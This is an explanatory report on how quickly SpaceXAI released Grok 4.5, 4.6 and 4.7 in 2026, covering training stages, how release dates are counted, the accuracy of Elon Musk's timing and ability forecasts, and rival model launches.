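# SpaceXAI's release pace from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7

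## SpaceXAI, the Grok models and how a new version is made

SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok, a series of large language models (AI systems that read and write text and computer code). It released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026 and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, 40 days later. Both models have a starting price of $2 per million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) sent in and $6 per million produced, but according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), Grok 4.7 has "a new, larger base model". A base model is the product of the first and largest phase of training, which usually takes months for models of this size, so Grok 4.7 very likely took more than 40 days to make. How to interpret the gap between the releases depends on how SpaceXAI arranges its work.

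### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded the company as xAI in March 2023, and the first Grok came out that November. Since then it has changed owners once and changed its name twice. The best source for the legal dates is SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which SpaceX filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It dates xAI's acquisition of X Holdings, the parent of the social network X, to 28 March 2025, and SpaceX's acquisition of xAI to 2 February 2026. Because both deals were, in the filing's words, "between entities under common control", SpaceX recast its past accounts to include the results of xAI and X. SpaceX's figures for 2025 can therefore include xAI's results, even though SpaceX did not own xAI until 2026.

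SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026, in what was then the largest initial public offering on record.

SpaceX bought Cursor, whose programming tool uses AI models to write and edit code, in three steps. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), an announcement by Cursor's law firm, SpaceX obtained an option to buy the company in April, together with a partnership to speed up model training. It exercised the option on 16 June, at a price of $60 billion in SpaceX shares, and some press reports treat that as the date of purchase. The deal took effect on 14 August, as Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) reported from a regulatory filing. Cursor was thus still a separate company when Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July and when Grok 4.6 came out two days before the deal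 took effect. But it was already helping SpaceXAI, whose *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) describes that model as "trained alongside Cursor".

xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), two months after Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company. On 4 October, after President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Musk posted that he would rename the company SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). It now trades under that name, but it was called SpaceXAI at each release from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7.

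### The stages of training

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Training changes these numbers in stages, each starting from the values the previous stage produced.

In base training, the first stage, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this stage. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI removed duplicate documents, scored the rest for quality and selected material by subject, then trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*, a secondhand account of Musk's posts, reports that a 1.5-trillion-parameter base called V9-Medium had finished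 base training, that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would follow, and that Musk expected a public release within weeks.

Supplemental training continues in much the same way on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data. It was a large part of the work on Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer supplemental run than Grok 4.5's, with an improved training recipe. The data included text generated by other models to teach reasoning and advanced technical concepts, as well as "high-quality engineering data". SpaceX is one possible source of such data. IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, reported Musk's statement of 21 July that SpaceX's engineering records would be used in supplemental training for a coming Grok model, except for material covered by US arms-export rules.

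The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample prompts paired with finished answers. This mainly makes its responses readable and puts them in the form users expect. An earlier release can speed up this step for a later one. SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 write the example answers for Grok 4.6 from scratch, across science, software engineering and office work, and then used automated checks to remove faulty ones. People would have needed far longer to write that much material.

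In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be another model or a program, such as one that checks whether repaired code passes its tests. SpaceXAI used hundreds of thousands of tasks for Grok 4.5, most of them multi-step software engineering and other technical work. Because one attempt can run for many hours, the company built its system to keep updating the model while other attempts are still running. Otherwise, thousands of chips would sit idle until the slowest attempts finished. Grok 4.6 trained on a wider range of work, including web development and computer-aided design. For Grok 4.7, the company made the training run longer and gave more weight to problems that take many hours.

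This stage has no natural end. The model can keep improving for as long as the run continues, so the release date depends on when the developer decides it is good enough to ship. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reports that SpaceX and Tesla employees were already using Grok 4.5 while reinforcement learning was still improving it. The model went on public sale ten days after Musk announced that private test. He could presumably have released a somewhat worse version a few weeks earlier, or a better one later.

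Safety work overlaps with the later stages. It includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, building filters around it, and testing both. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI reported its widest set of pre-release tests, with more to follow after release and some by third parties. For Grok 4.7, it reported "an entirely new safeguard stack". The company's launch announcements give no duration for this or any other stage.

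A new Grok version may not reach all customers on the same day. On launch day, Grok 4.6 was available in Cursor, in SpaceXAI's own programming tool Grok Build, and through the interface that lets other companies' software call the model. US government customers of Amazon's cloud business waited 16 days, until AWS (2026) added it to GovCloud on 28 August. Grok 4.5 reached buyers in the European Union later than elsewhere. A release interval is the number of days from the first public availability of one Grok version to that of the next, so these delays don't affect it.

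### Why releases can come faster than base models

Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, notes that AI companies often reuse a base model across several releases. Companies can release models more often than the length of base training would suggest, either by reusing a base model this way or by doing more than one training run at a time.

Some invented numbers make the effect plain. Suppose that base training takes 120 days and all the later stages together take 35.

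| How the company works | Days between releases |
|---|---|
| One model at a time, each on a new base, with no overlap | 155 |
| The next base run starts as soon as the last one ends; one release per base | 120 |
| As above, but three releases per base, evenly spaced | 40 |
| Three base runs at once, their starts 40 days apart; one release per base | 40 |

The last two rows give the same 40-day interval, so an outsider who knows only the interval cannot tell which arrangement produced it. The two arrangements need very different amounts of computing power. Making three releases from one base takes little more than repeated refinement, which uses comparatively little compute. Training three bases at the same time takes roughly three times as many chips as training one. If a company only divided its existing chips among three runs, each run would take about three times as long, and new bases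 would arrive no more often than before.

The three summer releases of 2026 seem to involve both methods. Grok 4.6 was most likely a second release on Grok 4.5's base. SpaceXAI wrote that it "builds on Grok 4.5", and began its account of the training with the supplemental run, without mentioning a new base. This is a fairly strong inference, but SpaceXAI never explicitly said that the two models share a base.

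Grok 4.7 has its own base, and its training overlapped with that of Grok 4.6. On 21 July, Musk posted about what he called the "2T run", for about two trillion parameters, and IT之家 reported that he expected it to finish that week. The run fits Grok 4.7 better than Grok 4.6, which people outside the company generally assumed it would produce, because The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* gives Musk's figure for Grok 4.7 as 2.1 trillion. If the match is right and the run ended when he expected, the base for Grok 4.7 was ready more than two weeks before Grok 4.6 went on sale, and SpaceXAI had about eight weeks for the remaining stages. That is longer than the 40 days between the releases, even without counting the base run.

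In late June, Musk described a more ambitious plan to release a model "trained entirely from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*, an article in the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体. Taken literally, this would mean a new base model for every release, as in the bottom row of the table. Grok 4.6, as SpaceXAI describes it, does not appear to have been trained from scratch.

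### Terms used in the tests

Comparing one Grok with the next also means comparing scores, and a score belongs to a model in a particular set-up.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Grok 4.6 has four levels (low, medium, high and xhigh), and some rival models have one called max. More effort generally improves answers but uses more tokens and takes longer. SpaceXAI's launch table for Grok 4.7 mostly compares the new model at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high, so some of the gain it shows may come from the higher setting.

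A harness is the software that gives a model tools, files and instructions so that it can carry out long tasks. SpaceXAI's Grok Bot harness, for instance, lets Grok 4.7 divide a job among several agents that work in parallel and check one another's output. The choice of harness can change a model's test score considerably. On version 1.0 of DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Grok 4.5 scored 62.0% and Claude Opus 4.8, from the rival developer Anthropic, scored 55.75%, each in its own company's harness. On version 1.1, where both models used the same harness, Grok 4.5 scored 53% and Opus 4.8 scored 59%. The test itself also changed between versions, so the harness may not account for the whole reversal.

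Cost per task is the average cost of having a model complete one test task. It depends on both the price of tokens and how many the model uses. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 produced 15,954 tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro, another software engineering test, against 67,020 for Opus 4.8. At $6 per million output tokens, Grok 4.5's output costs just under 10 cents a task, and Opus 4.8's would cost about 40 cents at the same price. Grok 4.7 has the same token price as Grok 4.6, but its cost per task could still differ if it uses a different number of tokens.

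The Intelligence Index, calculated by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines the results of several tests into one score. The version SpaceXAI cited for Grok 4.6 uses nine tests. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

The evidence about SpaceXAI's pace consists of release dates, Musk's forecasts, rivals' launches, disclosures about model size, test results and SpaceX's business record. Each has to be judged by how much it can show about the company's strategy since SpaceX bought xAI, because two quite different ways of working can produce the same 40-day gap between releases.

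## The dated record of Grok releases

SpaceXAI released five flagship Grok models between February and September 2026, counting those it released as xAI. A flagship is a developer's main general-purpose model. The table leaves out the company's voice, image and video models.

| Model | First public release in 2026 | Days since the previous flagship | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Main change |
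|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February, as a beta | – | Higher than Grok 4.3's | Several agents work on one request |
| Grok 4.3 | 17 April, as a beta | 59 | 37.5% / 58.3% below Grok 4.20's | Lower prices, better results on multi-step tasks |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 82 | $2 / $6 | New base model, with data from Cursor added |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 35 | $2 / $6 | Longer supplemental training, probably on Grok 4.5's base |
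| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 40 | $2 / $6 | New, larger base model and longer reinforcement learning |

Only the last two intervals are anywhere near a month, and both are longer than one.

### How firm the dates are

The three summer dates are well supported. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), the company's log of changes for software developers, lists all three, and the launch announcements for Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 carry the same dates. Someone has edited the log since, because even an entry from December 2024 calls the company SpaceXSI, the name Musk announced in October 2026. But outsiders recorded the launches as they happened. Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) appeared on 8 July, and Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the company's developer documentation, dates the new Grok 4.5 page to 18:17 UTC that day. It lists Grok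 4.6 at 16:17 UTC on 12 August. In the same update, SpaceXAI took down the Grok 4.5 page and made Grok 4.6 its recommended default, so Grok 4.5 had been the flagship for five weeks.

The two beta dates have much weaker support. The February date comes from two minor websites, *Grok 4.20 review 2026* (2026) and *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, which may have copied it from the same source. The April date comes from a single article, Stork.AI's *Grok 5*, which reports that xAI barely announced the Grok 4.3 beta and offered it only to subscribers paying $300 a month.

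The wider releases that followed are better documented. SpaceXAI's log lists Grok 4.20 on 10 March, when it reached the API (the interface other companies' software uses to call a model). The log has no entry for Grok 4.3, but Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) is dated 30 April. If the beta dates are right, subscribers had Grok 4.20 three weeks before developers did, and Grok 4.3 about two weeks before. With the later dates, the interval between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 is 51 days instead of 59, and the interval between Grok 4.3 and the next release is 69 days instead of 82. With either set of dates, the summer releases came faster than the spring ones.

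### What changed from one model to the next

Grok 4.20 came out 15 days after SpaceX bought xAI, so xAI almost certainly did most of the work on it before the deal. The release is therefore weak evidence of what SpaceX wanted from its new division. The model's main new feature was a version in which several agents handle a request together.

With Grok 4.3, xAI cut prices by 37.5% for input tokens and 58.3% for output tokens, but customers didn't necessarily save that much. Artificial Analysis spent $395 running its Intelligence Index tests on Grok 4.3, only about 20% less than on Grok 4.20, partly because the newer model produced about 44% more output tokens. The version of Grok 4.20 it tested was labeled "0309 v2", which suggests that xAI had already revised the model once without giving it a new number, and that numbered releases are an incomplete record of how often the company improved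 its models.

Grok 4.5 was a bigger step. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) quotes a post in which Musk described it as built on the V9 base model, "with Cursor data added in supplemental training". Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports that it was the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* noted that the company was pitching it more as a tool for coding and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with software tools) than as a consumer chatbot.

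On the day Grok 4.5 launched, SpaceXAI changed its documentation to recommend it in place of both Grok 4.3 and Grok Build 0.1, according to Tech Dev Notes. Grok Build 0.1, a specialised coding model, had entered early access on 19 May. If it counts as a release, the 82 days before Grok 4.5 split into gaps of 32 and 50 days.

SpaceXAI says it followed Grok 4.6's longer supplemental run with new rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This order suggests that the company returned to a version from before Grok 4.5's fine-tuning and repeated the later stages with better data, instead of continuing from the finished Grok 4.5. If so, the two models would share most of their general knowledge and differ mainly in how well they apply it to long tasks.

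SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 was especially good at turning a broad product idea into a working first version of an application, and better than Grok 4.5 at visual and interactive projects. It also said the model had begun to test its own work before moving on during long tasks. Grok 4.6 added a fourth reasoning-effort setting, xhigh, above the three that Grok 4.5 offered.

For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI changed the base model and, in later training, trained it to work natively with the Grok Bot harness, which the company had launched on 11 August, the day before Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.7 is better at managing long contexts and verifying its own work. The context window remained at 500,000 tokens.

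Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and the two versions were most likely built on the same base. Grok 4.7 followed 40 days later on a different base. Counting releases gives these two short intervals equal weight despite that difference.

All three summer models started at the same prices, $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so SpaceXAI did not raise its token prices to cover the cost of the larger base model. Anthropic was then charging $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios. For Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI lists double rates, $4 and $12, on prompts above 200,000 tokens, and a discounted rate of $0.50 per million tokens for input stored from an earlier request. Both models also have a faster variant that normally costs twice as much.

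### How the counting rule changes the pace

Most AI models reach the public in stages, so the measured pace depends on which stage counts as the release. The table at the start of this section uses the first day anyone outside the company could get the model, including paying beta users. Three other ways of choosing the release date give different intervals.

| Counting rule | 4.20 to 4.3 | 4.3 to 4.5 | 4.5 to 4.6 | 4.6 to 4.7 | Average |
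|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public release, betas included | 59 | 82 | 35 | 40 | 54 |
| Wider release for Grok 4.20 and 4.3 | 51 | 69 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Private test counted for Grok 4.5 | 59 | 72 | 45 | 40 | 54 |
| Google Cloud date used for Grok 4.6 | 59 | 82 | 44 | 31 | 54 |

The third row counts Grok 4.5 as released on 28 June, when Musk announced that SpaceX and Tesla employees were testing it. That date is a poor basis for comparing public releases, since nobody else could use the model. But the row shows how much the apparent speed-up from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 depends on when SpaceXAI chose to end a private test.

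The last row shows how mixing dates from different sellers distorts the intervals. On 12 August, customers could use Grok 4.6 in Cursor, Grok Build and the API, and through OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare, which offer models from many developers. AWS announced support in Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, on 19 August in *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* gives the release date as 21 August, nine days after the launch. Using that date lengthens the interval after Grok 4.5 from 35 days to 44 and shortens the one before Grok 4.7 from 40 to 31. SpaceXAI would then seem to have sped up sharply and reached a monthly schedule, though its own work would be unchanged. A fair count for Google's customers would need Google's dates for all three models.

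The average in that row stays at 54 days because it depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of intervals between them. Moving a date in the middle lengthens one interval and shortens the one next to it by the same number of days. This makes averages less sensitive than single intervals to delays at one seller, but they also hide any change of pace between the first and last dates.

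SpaceXAI gives a separate European Union release date for Grok 4.5, 17 July, but none for Grok 4.6. If Grok 4.6 was available there from its first day, European customers waited only 26 days between the two models.

The launch announcements for Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 give no release dates for the consumer Grok apps or for Grok on X. Shortly before Grok 4.5 came out, IANS reported that Grok on X was using a much smaller model called v8-small, so people who use Grok there may not get a new flagship model when programmers do. SpaceXAI said Grok 4.7 was available on "cloud platforms" on launch day but didn't name them.

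The 40-day gap between Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 holds up well under any sensible rule that dates both releases the same way, because both models reached Cursor, Grok Build and the API on the day SpaceXAI announced them. Neither had a known public beta.

### After Grok 4.7

SpaceXAI last updated its log on 13 November, 53 days after Grok 4.7 came out, and it lists no later flagship. The log also lacks an entry for Grok 4.3, so a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing came out. But it includes all three summer models, and the company added entries for a new voice model, Grok Voice 3.0, on 14 October and new content-moderation controls on 27 October. It would very likely have listed a new flagship too.

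If the company also released no new Grok model in the following three weeks, the gap had reached 75 days by 5 December, as long as the two completed intervals combined. Including this unfinished gap would raise the average interval since Grok 4.5 from 37.5 days to at least 50.

The idea that SpaceXAI releases a model every month therefore rests on two intervals, of 35 and 40 days. The second would have been about 31 days if Grok 4.7 had arrived around 12 September, the date The Standard reported in advance. Two intervals are too few to establish a regular schedule, and by mid-November the next one was already longer than either.

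These releases still came quickly by the company's earlier standards. In the API log, 97 days separate Grok 3 (3 April 2025) from Grok 4 (9 July 2025). Grok 4.1 Fast followed 133 days later, on 19 November 2025, and Grok 4.20 came 111 days after that. Intervals were shorter in the spring of 2026 and fell to five or six weeks in the summer. If the autumn gap reached 75 days, it was closer to the 69 days between the wider release of Grok 4.3 and the release of Grok 4.5 than to either summer interval.

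### What the dates leave out about development

A release date shows that a model was ready to sell by then, but not when work on it began. Other dates from 2026 suggest that SpaceXAI's work on successive models overlapped a good deal.

Musk disclosed the V9 base model in late May, about six weeks before Grok 4.5 went on sale. SpaceXAI could have started the supplemental training for Grok 4.6 as soon as V9 was finished, which would have given it up to about eleven weeks from that stage to release, or somewhat more if V9 was ready before Musk mentioned it. Grok 4.5 wrote the fine-tuning examples for Grok 4.6, so SpaceXAI needed a working version of Grok 4.5 before it could produce them. It had one by 28 June, 45 days before Grok 4.6 came out. Even for the last stages, SpaceXAI therefore had more time than the 35 days between the releases of Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

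The next base model was also well under way by then. Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026), a minor site's account of a post by Musk, reports that on 18 July, ten days after Grok 4.5 went on sale, he expected the two-trillion-parameter run to finish the following week. A run of that size had very likely started before Grok 4.5 was released. If it produced the base for Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI was working on Grok 4.7 before it had released either Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6.

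Grok 5 is the most extreme case. xAI confirmed in January 2026 that the model was in training, according to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a post on the blog of CometAPI, which sells access to AI models. In August, Musk told investors that he planned to release it before the end of the year. All five flagships in the table came out after xAI's confirmation. By mid-November, at least nine months after it, SpaceXAI's log still had no entry for Grok 5.

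## Elon Musk's forecasts for Grok 4.7 and what happened

Musk forecast the release date of Grok 4.7 at least four times between July and September 2026, and the model came out later than each forecast. In August he also expected it to beat every model then available, but by mid-September he expected it to roughly match one of them.

### Release dates

The table counts days to the release on 21 September and treats "a few more days" as three to five.

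| Date of forecast | Forecast wait | Implied release date | Actual wait | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Four weeks | 21 August | 59 days | 31 |
| About 12 August | Three to four weeks | 2 to 9 September | 40 days | 12 to 19 |
| 2 September | Ten days | 12 September | 19 days | 9 |
| 11 September | A few more days | 14 to 16 September | 10 days | 5 to 7 |

In his first forecast, Musk said Grok 4.6 would come in two weeks and Grok 4.7 in four, according to 东方财富网's *马斯克称：Grok4.6将于两周后推出 Grok4.7将于四周后推出* (2026), a news flash on a Chinese financial site. The flash appeared early on 25 July in Beijing, when it was still 24 July in the US. The implied release date for Grok 4.7 is 21 August counting from the US date, or 22 August counting from the Beijing date. Time zones make the other dates uncertain by a day too.

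Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reported the second forecast in the week Grok 4.6 came out. IT之家's *马斯克预告Grok 4.7* (2026) reported the ten-day forecast and took it to mean 12 September. Musk announced a delay about a day before that deadline, and 鞭牛士's *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026), another Chinese technology report, carried the announcement while it was still 11 September in California.

All four forecasts were for the same release, so they describe a single delay. Most of that 31-day delay built up early. On 24 July Musk expected Grok 4.7 in four weeks, and 19 days later he still expected it in three or four. By 2 September the release date implied by his forecasts had moved 22 days, from 21 August to 12 September. The fault he reported on 11 September can directly explain only the last nine days of the delay, unless it had been slowing the work before he mentioned it.

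In between, Musk made a vaguer forecast. *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) quotes a post in which he put Grok 4.6 at "around August 7" and Grok 4.7 "a few weeks later". Within four days, the planned gap between the two models had changed from two weeks to a few weeks.

Doubling Musk's stated wait would have given a good estimate of Grok 4.7's release date. Doubling the July forecast gives 18 September, and doubling the ten-day one gives 22 September. But this pattern doesn't hold for the previous two releases. Grok 4.6 took 19 days, and Musk had forecast 14. Grok 4.5 came out a day early. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported on 8 July that Musk expected to open it to the public on 9 July, but SpaceXAI released it later on 8 July. SpaceX and Tesla employees had by then been testing Grok 4.5 for ten days, and there was little left to do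 except put it on sale, whereas Grok 4.7 still needed more training when Musk said ten days.

### The fault behind the September delay

Musk explained that reinforcement learning might have penalised long responses too heavily. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reported that the model was giving up too early on difficult tasks and not checking its work rigorously.

A penalty on length can produce both problems. If the grader in reinforcement learning scores only correctness, extra text doesn't lower the model's score, and the model can learn to write far more than it needs to. Customers then pay for and wait for the extra tokens. Developers can counter this by subtracting from the score for each token.

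In this invented example, a correct result earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. A light penalty subtracts 0.1 points per 100,000 tokens, and a heavy one subtracts 0.3. The last two columns show the average score.

| What the model does | Chance of success | Tokens used | Light penalty | Heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, stops early | 20% | 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Hard task, keeps working | 60% | 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
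| Easier task, doesn't check | 90% | 20,000 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Easier task, checks | 94% | 40,000 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Persistence and checking score better under the light penalty but worse under the heavy one, even though they still produce more correct answers. Training with the heavy penalty would therefore push the model to stop early and skip its checks. The effect is largest on long tasks, because the penalty grows with every token while the reward for success stays at 1 point. The risk was especially high for Grok 4.7 because SpaceXAI had weighted its training towards problems that take many hours.

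SpaceXAI also had a reason to set the penalty high. In the post that Mullick quotes, Musk had promised that Grok 4.7 would have "even better token efficiency" than Grok 4.6. A heavier penalty is an obvious way to improve efficiency, but no one has shown that it caused the fault.

The fix would be to reduce the penalty and train the model for longer so that it relearns the habits it lost, which could plausibly be done in ten days. At launch, SpaceXAI said Grok 4.7 "works longer on difficult tasks" and checks its own work more carefully. Musk had complained about those two behaviours, so the fix probably worked at least in part. However, the company was presumably comparing the model with Grok 4.6, not the version it held back.

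The penalty may not fully explain the weakness either, and Musk offered it only as a possible cause. AIX财经's *Grok 4.6发布* (2026), a Chinese business article published two days after Grok 4.6 came out, judged that model good at understanding a problem and getting started but not yet reliable at finishing long tasks, so some of the weakness may predate Grok 4.7's training.

### Forecasts of ability

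Musk made more specific claims about Grok 4.7's abilities than company founders often make about their products. Some are easy to check against SpaceXAI's launch table, which compares the model with Grok 4.6 and two rival models on seven tests.

| Date | Forecast for Grok 4.7 | Outcome at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Better than Grok 4.6 in every way, but slightly slower to serve | Higher scores on all seven tests, at the same speed |
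| Mid-August | Will exceed all current models | Wrong: GPT-5.6 Sol, already available in August, scored higher on two tests |
| Mid-August | Would be surprised if any model beat it in real-world engineering | Led in electrical engineering, but a rival led each of the two software engineering tests |
| 14 September | Roughly equal to Claude Opus 5.0, not 5.1 | The table has no column for Opus 5 |

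The July forecast was the most modest and held up best. Its one reservation, about speed, proved unnecessary.

Musk's boldest forecast was that Grok 4.7 would surpass every model. He made it when he reposted a 13 August post by the AI startup Cognition, a customer, which said that Grok 4.6 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but still trailed Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. Axios reported a slightly narrower version, that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after more training on SpaceX data. According to The Standard, Musk said that Anthropic might soon release improved models, but that SpaceXAI's training data was strong and unique.

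A month later he had given up on that forecast. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that he put Grok 4.7 at about the level of Opus 5 and said its multimodal abilities (handling images and other non-text material) still needed fixing. New launches by rivals can't explain the change, because Opus 5 was already out when Cognition ranked it above Grok 4.6. A model that only equalled Opus 5 would not have exceeded every model available in August.

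The more likely reason is that Musk had better information. In August he was judging an unfinished model, partly by what he expected from the SpaceX data. By mid-September SpaceXAI had a nearly finished one to test. He then moved his larger hopes to later versions, predicting that Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement, Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and Grok 5 might surpass everything. When a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would come to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), Musk replied that Grok 5 would be the one.

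### A monthly schedule or release when ready

Musk may have based these forecasts on a fixed monthly calendar at SpaceXAI. The main evidence is his plan for monthly releases, which 财联社's *马斯克：今年每月都发布一个全新大模型* (2026) dates to 28 June. SpaceXAI kept to the plan's timing at first, releasing one flagship each in July, August and September. The date Musk gave on 2 September for Grok 4.7 was also exactly a month after Grok 4.6.

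The alternative is that the company released each model when it judged the model ready, and Musk was too optimistic about the timing. This explains more of the record. A company working to a monthly calendar would not have planned to release Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 two weeks apart, as Musk did in July. That plan makes sense if each model had its own training run and the two runs happened to be finishing at about the same time. The September delay also supports this explanation, because SpaceXAI held Grok 4.7 back when it could have shipped a flawed version on 12 September and repaired it in the next release.

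Grok 4.8's delay is further evidence against a fixed release calendar. On 14 September Musk said the model would finish training that week and start reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* reports that he announced the start of that stage only on 10 November, about eight weeks later, though it may have begun somewhat earlier. He gave a rewrite of the company's software as one reason for the long development. SpaceXAI had replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used programs for training and running models, with its own systems in C and C++, and had also heavily revised the examples for supervised fine-tuning. A company that prioritized monthly releases would probably have postponed the rewrite until a quieter time or kept the old software running alongside it.

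Musk said a limited group of Grok Bot users would get Grok 4.8 later that week. If they did, and if such a test counts as a release, it came between seven and eight weeks after Grok 4.7. That is shorter than the wait for a full launch, but still nearly twice the interval of a monthly schedule.

The forecasts are strong evidence that SpaceXAI did not keep to a release calendar regardless of quality. "Release when ready" is harder to test, because almost any set of intervals would fit it. It is also compatible with an internal monthly target, since SpaceXAI may well have aimed for a model a month and let the date slip whenever the model wasn't good enough.

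### What Musk's forecasts are worth as evidence

Musk has inside knowledge of Grok, and in late July he correctly described Grok 4.6 as a model with improved fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to be followed by a larger Grok 4.7. His posts are therefore fairly good evidence of what SpaceXAI was building and in what order, but much weaker evidence of when it would finish.

He also had reason to be optimistic in public, because SpaceX had been listed for two months when he made his August forecasts and investors could trade on them. Newsquawk's *SpaceX (SPCX) CEO Musk says Grok 4.7 is significantly better than 4.6* carried the three-to-four-week forecast as market news, under the company's ticker symbol. In the commentary below the headline, Newsquawk wrongly states that SpaceX has no listed shares, so the commentary is a poor guide to how the forecast affected the shares. But Newsquawk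 also calls Musk's record of aggressive timelines "well established", which fits what happened with Grok 4.7.

A software company choosing between Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 might also put off the decision if it believes a better Grok is three weeks away. An early date can put pressure on SpaceXAI's staff too. Missing that date by a few weeks does little harm by comparison, especially if the model is good when it arrives.

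These incentives make Musk's unfavourable statements more credible than his boasts. He had little to gain from announcing a training fault, from placing Grok 4.7 below Opus 5.1, or from saying in November that Grok 4.8 did not impress him in its current state. His favourable forecasts deserve less trust the further ahead they reach, especially his plan to release Grok 5 by the end of the year. He was very unlikely to meet that date, because Grok 4.8 was still in reinforcement learning on 10 November and Grok 4.9 was due before Grok 5.

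## When OpenAI, Anthropic and others released their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a new top model in the first three days of September, and both launched another model the day after SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 later that month. The table lists the Grok releases alongside other developers' main releases between July and early December 2026. "By" means the model was out on that date but may have been released earlier.

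| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 |
| 9 or 10 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (limited preview from 26 June) |
| 9 or 10 July | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 |
| 12 August | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (selected organisations first) |
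| By 4 September | Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| 21 September | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 29 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| By 27 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon |
| By 27 October | Meta | Muse Wonder Full |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
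| By 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

Some of these dates come from the developers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the date of the limited preview, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives the date of that launch. Anthropic published its test results for Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Other dates come from people who recorded the launches at the time. AWS (2026) announced on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was generally available, and the programmer Willison (2026) noted the arrival of Claude Opus 5 on 24 July in a blog post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The dates for Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 are the least exact because they are the days when Artificial Analysis published results for those models.

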